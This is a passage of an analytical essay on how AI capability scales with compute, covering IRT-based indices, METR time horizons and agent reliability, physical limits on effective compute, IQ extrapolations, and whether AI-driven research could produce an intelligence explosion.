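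The contrast between apes and language models depends partly on how each is scored. People usually judge language models by test scores, and apes and humans by what each species has achieved. On the ManyPrimates memory test, the fitted line predicts that a human-sized brain would score only 14 percentage points higher than a chimpanzee's, which is no more striking than a new model's gain on an exam.

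### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) gives test designers a principled way to space a scale. It uses the S-shaped curve on which the LessWrong essay based its exchange rate. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes the simplest version, in which the curve is equally steep for every question and the odds of a correct answer are *e* to the power θ − *d*, where θ is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88 per cent if their ability is two units higher and 12 per cent if it is two units lower. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, as with the difference between two players' Elo ratings, which use the same curve in different units.

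Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, so ability on this scale is a logarithm of odds. We could instead define *A* as *e* to the power θ and *B* as *e* to the power *d*. The chance of success is then *A* / (*A* + *B*), and the predictions are the same for every person and question. We therefore can't use test results to determine whether θ or *A* is the true measure of ability.

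Ho and colleagues built the method behind the ECI on the same curve. They assumed that model *m* scores

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark *b*, where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since shifting or rescaling all the capabilities and difficulties leaves the fit unchanged, they had to choose a zero and a unit, and took both from a language test called WinoGrande. Epoch AI later rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

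Unlike standard IRT, the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence without adding information. The method also reduces ability to one number, although Anthropic's models do better than it predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Ho and colleagues built the scale without using compute, then compared it with training compute for four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Capability rose roughly linearly with the natural logarithm of training compute, with an average slope of 0.168. At that slope, ten times more compute multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, and by about 7 on one with a steepness of 5.

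That regularity doesn't depend on how we space the scale, because we calculate odds directly from success rates. The odds grow as a power of compute, and the logarithm appears only when we take the log of the odds and call it capability. But the evidence is thin, because the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations and four models are too few to test well whether the relationship is a straight line.

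### Is the logarithmic scale the natural one?

The LessWrong essay that valued a tenfold increase in effective compute at about 50 IQ points accepts that any scale that preserves the right order is valid, but argues that the logarithmic one is more informative because it gives the simplest description of how models' benchmark scores climb. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores follow symmetrical curves. On a linear axis these curves would be lopsided, and the curve for a benchmark that models mastered between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would look a hundred times wider than the curve for one they mastered between 10²³ and 10²⁴.

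One commenter objected that benchmark makers design their tests to produce such curves, which can explain the similar widths. Makers who want a test to last a year or two choose questions that are hard enough. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as the essay assumes, the test will span one or two orders of magnitude of effective compute, whatever the relationship between compute and intelligence. Design explains the symmetry less easily, although a test with an even mix of easy and hard questions would tend to produce a symmetric curve.

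Release date is another possible confounder. Effective compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so plotting ability against its logarithm looks much like plotting ability against time. Any ability that improved steadily for some other reason would seem to grow with the logarithm of compute. The Llama comparison avoids this problem because the models in each generation came out at about the same time.

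The essay also cites IQ as evidence. Test makers can define IQ by rank or by item response theory (IRT), and the essay reports that the two versions are almost linearly related between about 70 and 145. This shows that people's abilities follow a bell curve when measured in log odds. It is weak evidence about compute, because nobody has tested the same person before and after a tenfold increase in compute. The best reason to use the logarithmic scale is that differences on it predict who will succeed at which tasks, but that doesn't make every step on it equally valuable.

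### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. They gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

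This is close to IRT, with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty. The horizon converts the agent's ability from a logarithm back into minutes, so we should expect it to grow exponentially when the ability score grows linearly. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly *e* to the power 3.69*C* − 4.58. This formula accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The 24-point ECI gap between them corresponds to a 48-fold difference in task length.

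In the 2025 study the horizon doubled every 207 days, or 3.4-fold a year. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which is eightfold a year. ECI rose by about 15 points a year over the same period. To compare the horizon with compute, we can divide logarithms:

$$\frac{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth in horizon})}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth in effective compute})} = \frac{\log_{10} 8}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 0.8.$$

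So the horizon has grown as effective compute to the power 0.8, which is close to proportional. This is our own rough arithmetic, and it depends heavily on the inputs:

| Yearly growth in horizon | Yearly growth in effective compute | Power | Horizon gain from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 12 times | 0.84 | 6.9 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| 8 times | 220 times | 0.39 | 2.4 times |
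| 3.4 times | 15 times | 0.45 | 2.8 times |

Even at the lowest of these figures, task length more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The calculation also attributes all the gains over the period to compute, whatever their source, as the yearly estimates for ECI do.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because its suite has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) changed the suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR (2026) also thinks that correcting errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it can't rule out no change or a cut of 60 per cent.

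Growth rates are less sensitive to measurement error than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

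Human time isn't an evenly spaced measure of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in the systems, and a tenfold gain today probably reflects more improvement than one a few years ago.

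The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In November 2026 METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

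### Why reliability stretches the horizon

An agent that can do a day's work might seem able to do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why it often can't. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time, and any failure ruins the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50 per cent horizon *h* is its half-life:

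$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Halving its failure rate doubles its horizon, the length of work it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing.

Small gains in reliability therefore look large. An agent with a one-hour horizon gets through each minute without failing 98.9 per cent of the time. A two-hour horizon needs 99.4 per cent and a ten-hour horizon 99.9, so one percentage point of per-minute reliability separates an agent that can work for an hour from one that can work for ten. Both measures are accurate, but the horizon matters more than the per-minute rate to someone who wants to hand over a long job.

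The model also predicts the horizon at other success rates. The horizon at 80 per cent success should be about a third as long as at 50 per cent, and at 99 per cent about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. Across models, METR found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon.

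Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) found a constant rate implausible, since a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one. He fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, where *k* = 1 means a constant failure rate and a value below 1 means a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and noted that successive models had improved by failing less at every stage, while *k* hardly changed.

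Improvements in reliability lengthen the horizon even more on Hamilton's curve, where halving the failure rate at every stage multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power 1/*k*, or about 3.2 when *k* is 0.6.

But a falling curve doesn't show that agents get more reliable as they work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even when the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Average success is 75 per cent at 10 minutes, 47 per cent at 100 and 44 per cent at 200. The decline slows sharply, although the failure rate within each task stays constant.

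Repeated runs of the same task help to show whether agents fail through random slips or because they can't do the task. Zhao cites an analysis in which agents either always succeeded or always failed at 83 per cent of METR's tasks, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. This suggests that random slips explain less of the failure than the half-life model implies, and that much of the growth in horizons came from models becoming able to do tasks they previously couldn't. Zhao also finds hints that the failure rate rises during a task, but these estimates rest on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data.

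### From scores to results

Altman's response to logarithmic returns is that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential. Suppose intelligence, *I*, rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in resources. If value grew as 10 to the power *I*, it would be proportional to resources. Super-exponential growth is faster than that. If value grew as 10 to the power *I*², for example, one tenfold increase in resources would multiply value by ten, two would multiply it by 10,000 and three by a billion. Altman's claim is very strong, and nobody can check it directly without a scale for *I*.

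In his Forethought essay, Ord makes the weaker claim that real-world effects may scale much better than test scores do. He adds that if financial returns grew faster than spending, it would make sense for a few companies each to invest as much as they could, which is roughly what has happened.

OpenAI has published two charts in which its compute and its revenue both triple each year. In the discussion he hosted with Tremlett, Ord doubted that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, and he thought it would be a fluke if revenue, which also depends on competition and on finding new customers, rose in direct proportion to compute. Revenue may instead determine how much compute OpenAI can afford. He did not expect that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

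Another participant estimated the value of a longer time horizon by assuming that a task's value is proportional to its length, as it is when an employer pays by the hour, though he thought this too simple. Under that assumption, an eightfold longer horizon would make each task worth eight times as much, which would outpace the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The evidence supports his doubt. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no link between a task's price and a model's success rate. METR, which reports the result, doesn't know why.

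Where minds compete, the size of the lead matters more than either score. The LessWrong essay describes ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, each of whom reliably beats the one before. The tenth isn't ten times as intelligent as the first in any useful sense, because the ratio of two logarithmic scores depends on where the scale's zero is set. On the essay's curve, if one mind completes a task 99 per cent of the time, a mind 100 IQ points lower completes it about 1.5 per cent of the time. The stronger side could win by steering the contest towards such tasks. Logarithmic returns don't weaken this advantage, since each tenfold increase in compute adds as much to the lead as the one before, although luck would make it less decisive, as it does in poker.

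Outside a contest, weaker minds can make up for a lower success rate by trying again. Fourteen independent attempts at a task with a 5 per cent chance of success give a better than even chance that at least one will work. This requires that someone can recognise the right answer and that the attempts are independent. METR's repeated runs suggest that an AI's attempts often aren't, so fourteen different researchers might do better than fourteen copies of one model.

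According to the essay, the first minds to reach a new level of difficulty will probably find many easy discoveries there, so such minds could be much more valuable at first than once they are common, especially if problems are densely packed just above the human level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than METR's chart suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He attributes the gap to the choice of test tasks, which a computer can score automatically, whereas most work is messier. If he is right, the near-proportional growth in horizons applies to tasks that favour the models, and the return to compute on ordinary work is lower. He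 had only a few months of data, and little or none from Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than its models' scores show. In a METR investigation summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two figures cover different periods, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine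 the gap closely.

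## How far beyond people could machines get if returns stay logarithmic?

A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so how far machines can get beyond people depends on how many more times developers can multiply effective compute by ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, tries to estimate that number. It considers only physical limits, not money, regulation or anything else that might slow AI down.

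### Counting the tenfolds

Developers can raise effective compute with better software, better chips or more chips. To estimate how much software could improve, Forethought compares model training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, while training a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would take about 10²⁹. Even if each of the model's computations were as useful as a brain's, its training would take 100,000 times as many as a person's learning, so better software could cut training compute by at least that factor.

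Brains are not ideal learners either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution arrived at the brain's design by blind search. Forethought estimates that improving on the brain could add another four to ten orders of magnitude, and settles on 12 in total. This is the least certain part of the count, because it depends on expressing the brain's computation in FLOP, and forecasts built on that conversion have a poor record.

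Chips have a firmer limit. Erasing one bit of information always releases some heat (Landauer's limit), so one joule of energy allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At about ten erasures per FLOP, a chip at this limit would do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's roughly 10¹³. Epoch AI thinks today's kind of chip could improve only about 200-fold, so most of that gain would need new technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

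Chip production could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the sun's output would multiply the energy supply another billion times.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
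| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all of the sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.8 orders of magnitude in seven years. At that pace, software would take about 30 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude. The fastest estimate the paper cites, which covers improvements at every stage of development, is tenfold a year.

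Better software may also depend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the best training methods have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In their extreme case, capability equals the smaller of algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* stays fixed, better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, and then progress stops. In that case, a developer who could not buy more chips would get only part of the 12 orders of magnitude.

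### The next few years

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of all AI chips will rise by half each year and tenfold in about five and a half years, which can't go on for long. In the summary Open Philanthropy published in 2023, Davidson estimated that without help from AI, effective compute in the largest run would at first grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with growth slowing to about 0.4 once developers could no longer increase their share of the chips.

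Companies could shift some compute to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on them. But most of the rest went to experiments, and cutting those would slow the search for better algorithms.

If Epoch AI is right that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's is feasible by 2030, it would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times as much as Grok 4. That is 2.6 orders of magnitude in five years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, they would add another 2.4 orders of magnitude, for a total of five, or one a year.

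Such a run would also need a great deal of text. By the Chinchilla rule, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would suit a model with about 40 trillion parameters trained on 800 trillion tokens, almost 600 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. The quality of that text is another problem. The LessWrong essay that put the gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute at about 50 IQ points expresses doubt that a model can easily learn to think at an IQ of 200 from text by people with IQs of 50 to 150. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate new problems and check the answers automatically, but in most other subjects, getting better data requires research.

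Local opposition could slow growth in compute before physical limits do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### IQ 300, IQ 1,000 and IQ 2,000

At a rate of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, the LessWrong essay forecasts that machines might reach an IQ of 300 to 500 by the early 2030s. By the same rate, it estimates that going from 100 to 1,000 would take about 18 tenfold increases, and that an IQ of around 2,000 would be physically impossible to build in the solar system.

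All three depend heavily on the rate, for which the author allows an error of a factor of two. Starting from the score of about 125 that TrackingAI recorded in 2026, the possible outcomes are:

| Further growth in effective compute | 25 points per tenfold | 50 points per tenfold | 100 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 200 | 275 | 425 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 275 | 425 | 725 |
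| 10 orders of magnitude | 375 | 625 | 1,125 |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds 50 IQ points and compute grows tenfold a year, a machine reaches an IQ of 325 in 2030 and 525 in 2034, as in the first forecast. At 25 points per tenfold increase, it reaches 225 in 2030 and 300 in 2033. If scores instead keep rising by the 15 to 20 points a year that TrackingAI measured, they will be between 215 and 245 in 2032. That pace may be a lower bound, but it is the only one of these rates that comes from giving models IQ questions.

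The second forecast led the author to conclude that an IQ of 1,000 was far out of reach. Better chips could supply about five of the 18 orders of magnitude needed, and the author would be surprised if better algorithms supplied many more than five, leaving a shortfall of about eight. Forethought disagrees almost entirely about software, estimating 12 orders of magnitude from software and six from chips, which add up to 18 with no growth in chip production. The assumed rate of IQ gain matters as much. At 100 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching 1,000 takes only nine orders of magnitude, while at 25 points it takes 36, more than Forethought's estimate for the whole solar system.

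The author gets the limit near 2,000 by assuming that machines using all of the sun's power could do about 10²⁵ times as much computing as today's chips, then adding an allowance for better algorithms. Forethought's estimate of 32 orders of magnitude already includes software. At 50 points each, that gives an IQ of about 1,700, which is fairly close to the author's limit. With the other two rates, the limit would be about 900 or 3,300. Using the power of all 200 billion stars in the galaxy would add only another 11 orders of magnitude, or about 570 points at the essay's rate.

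An IQ of 300, like one of 220, can only be a prediction about success on tasks, not a rank among people. On the essay's curve, 100 points multiply the odds of success by about 6,600, so a machine with an IQ of 300 would have an even chance on questions that a mind with an IQ of 200 gets right about once in 6,600 tries. Nobody has written such questions or checked the answers. The evidence that IQ behaves like this kind of scale covers only about 70 to 145, and everything above that is extrapolation. The essay also predicts that machines' abilities will be uneven, with IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming but lower in geology, creative writing or urban planning.

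### When ability feeds back into research

So far, people have supplied every tenfold increase in compute. AI that is good at AI research could help produce the next one, which is how I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin. Logarithmic returns seem to rule out such an explosion, but research output might rise exponentially with ability, which would cancel their effect.

Let *E* be effective compute and *I* ability, so that *I* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*E*). Suppose that every *m* additional points of ability make research output, *R*, ten times larger. Then, for some constant,

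$$R = \text{constant} \times 10^{I/m} = \text{constant} \times E^{\,b/m}.$$

If points grow with the logarithm of compute and research output grows exponentially with points, output is a power of compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute adds 50 points and 50 points multiply research output by ten, output is proportional to compute. If it takes 100 points to multiply output by ten, output grows only as the square root of compute.

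Better research then has to produce better algorithms. Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With physical compute fixed, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so we can replace *R* with *A* to the power *b*/*m*. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

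$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda b/m \,-\, \beta}.$$

Progress speeds up if the exponent is positive, which happens when

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \frac{b}{m} > 1.$$

The first factor is the return to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, define it by how much software efficiency grows when research input doubles. The return is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

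If λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months when *b*/*m* is 1.5, and 17, 24 and 34 months when it is 0.5. Ten doublings, which add about 150 IQ points at the essay's rate, take a little over three years in the first case and 75 years in the second, although returns to compute are logarithmic with the same slope in both.

In the faster case the equations predict infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years, which can't happen. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord explains that the equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in rounds that each take time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall towards zero, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain in each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially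 for a while.

One of Ord's examples is an old thought experiment about computers that double in speed every two years. If AI researchers running on those computers did all the work of designing the next ones, the second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But building a chip factory or training a large model takes some minimum amount of time. Ord therefore expects progress to accelerate from the pace of human researchers to the pace of machines, continue at that faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

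He also shows that an explosion would still be visible on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm, though more slowly.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify this condition. They assumed a return to research of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They used Epoch AI's data for the gain from compute, about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, or tenfold for every 15 points.

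They then compared this with the productivity gains people report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain works out at 9 per cent per point.

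The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is not as comfortable as it looks. If the first eight of those 16 points had brought no uplift, the other eight would have brought about 17 per cent each. The required figure is just as uncertain:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | ECI points per tenfold | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3 times | 12 | 1.0 | 19% |
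| 10 times | 15 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | 8 | 2.1 | 13% |

The lower ECI figures assume that the index rises 14 points a year while raw compute grows fivefold. All four rows assume that research inputs tripled each year. The reported 9 per cent is enough only in the third row.

Productivity reports also overstate the gain in research overall, because much of a laboratory's progress depends on compute for experiments, which faster programming does not provide. A broader survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists called the link from ability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

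Company data suggest that the link is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart discussed in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth by late August. At Anthropic, staff compared human and AI choices at decision points in research. The AI's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI's figures measure how much researchers use AI, and Anthropic's comparison measures the quality of the AI's judgement, but neither measures how much faster research went.

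METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, since it found that capability there was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, which over 16 ECI points would be 16 per cent per point, just above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the company's best internal model is probably more than 16 points ahead, which would make the gain per point smaller. Progress can also speed up once without the loop sustaining itself. Naam found slower growth in OpenAI's internal data, which points the other way.

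Acceleration could also run out. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency only doubles, because the other stage still needs as much compute as before. Some algorithms are also close to perfect already, and code that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues think that such temporary accelerations are very likely, and that AI may improve much more at tasks a computer can score than at other tasks.

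Forecasters disagree about what would happen after research is fully automated. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and the output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more nearly linear progress, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and friction. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

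### One smarter mind or many more of them

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence confuses growth in the number or speed of AIs with growth in their ability. Running twice as many copies of a model takes about twice the compute, as does running one copy twice as fast, at least until the hardware reaches its limit. But the LessWrong essay estimates that a model with 100 more IQ points needs about ten times as much compute to run, not counting training. At that rate, the compute that could run a million AIs with an IQ of 140 could run about three million with an IQ of 90.

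A company that trained an AI as good as its best researchers could therefore have a huge workforce even if no single mind were superhuman. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that only "double digits" of top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined that such a workforce would run at more than ten times human speed and gain five or more orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year.

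In many models of an intelligence explosion, the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord points out that when economists let *A* stand for efficiency, they are modelling a "labour explosion" in which each worker stays equally clever. He regards this explosion as a lower bound, because the same workers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent.

Davidson guessed in 2023 that software efficiency was doubling every year and that human-level AI would make software research more than ten times larger. If progress sped up in proportion, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of three orders of magnitude. That would add 150 IQ points at the essay's rate of 50 points per order of magnitude, or 54 at the rate of 18 that Redwood Research derived from exam scores. Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of human-level AI, which looks plausible at the higher rate and doubtful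 at the lower.

An older study cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that one additional ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. The 15 points gained from a tenfold increase in effective training compute are then worth between ten and 90 times as many copies. A smarter model can therefore be a better investment than a larger workforce, even though ability has logarithmic returns. The same figures can also be used to check the feedback condition. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes to AI labour, but if companies divide their budgets efficiently, that share would have to be between half and all before an additional ECI point raised research effort by 15 per cent.

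Copies also can't do everything that a smarter mind can. A problem far beyond one copy is probably beyond a million identical ones, and people may have to wait for an experiment or a factory no matter how many researchers they have. Epoch AI's researchers find it quite plausible that fully automated AI research would leave human experts far behind. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of excellent workers is what holds back the rest of technology.

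A developer can also make a model more capable by having it think for longer, but that quickly gets expensive. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if developers got the equivalent of two GPT generations entirely from longer thinking, each use would need about 10,000 times more compute. An AI worker that might have cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. People might see what a superhuman system can do years before anyone could afford to run many such systems.

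### How soon would the gap match the step from ape to human?

The IQ scale gives a rough way to compare the two patterns. At 70 to 110 points per tenfold increase in brain size, the difference in brain weight between a chimpanzee and a person corresponds to 40 to 60 points. If size accounts for half of the ape-to-human step, the whole step is about 100 points, and if it accounts for a quarter, about 200. The table gives the increase in effective compute that would take a machine from matching the best people to one such step beyond them.

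| Basis for the rate | IQ points per tenfold | Tenfolds if the step is 100 points | Tenfolds if the step is 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain size, matched to lifetime learning | 70 to 110 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| Human brain size, matched to model size | 35 to 55 | 1.8 to 2.9 | 3.6 to 5.7 |
| LessWrong essay | 25 to 100 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 8 |
| IQ questions and exams | 15 to 20 | 5 to 7 | 10 to 13 |

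If machines gain ability at the rate that brain size suggests, and effective compute grows tenfold each year, they will go from matching us to being as far above us as we are above chimpanzees in one to six years. At the rate that exams and IQ questions suggest, this will take five to 13 years. That range becomes 12 to 33 years if effective compute grows by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, as Davidson expected without help from AI, and falls below five years if automated research triples the growth rate. Even the largest figure in the table is within the 18 orders of magnitude that better software and chips might provide.

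So logarithmic returns alone do not rule out such a gap. It would never open only if growth in effective compute stopped early or returns became worse than logarithmic. Returns are already worse than logarithmic for loss. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 70 per cent as much loss as the one before. If gains in ability shrank at that rate, a first gain of 18 points would lead to a total gain of at most 60 points, however much compute was used, and a first gain of 50 points would lead to at most about 167. Cunningham and colleagues see no sign of such shrinking in the ECI, which has stayed close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, although their data are thin after 2024.

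How far machines could surpass people may depend on the kind of work. Ord notes that recent progress has relied on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off on other tasks. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict weather and other chaotic systems far ahead.
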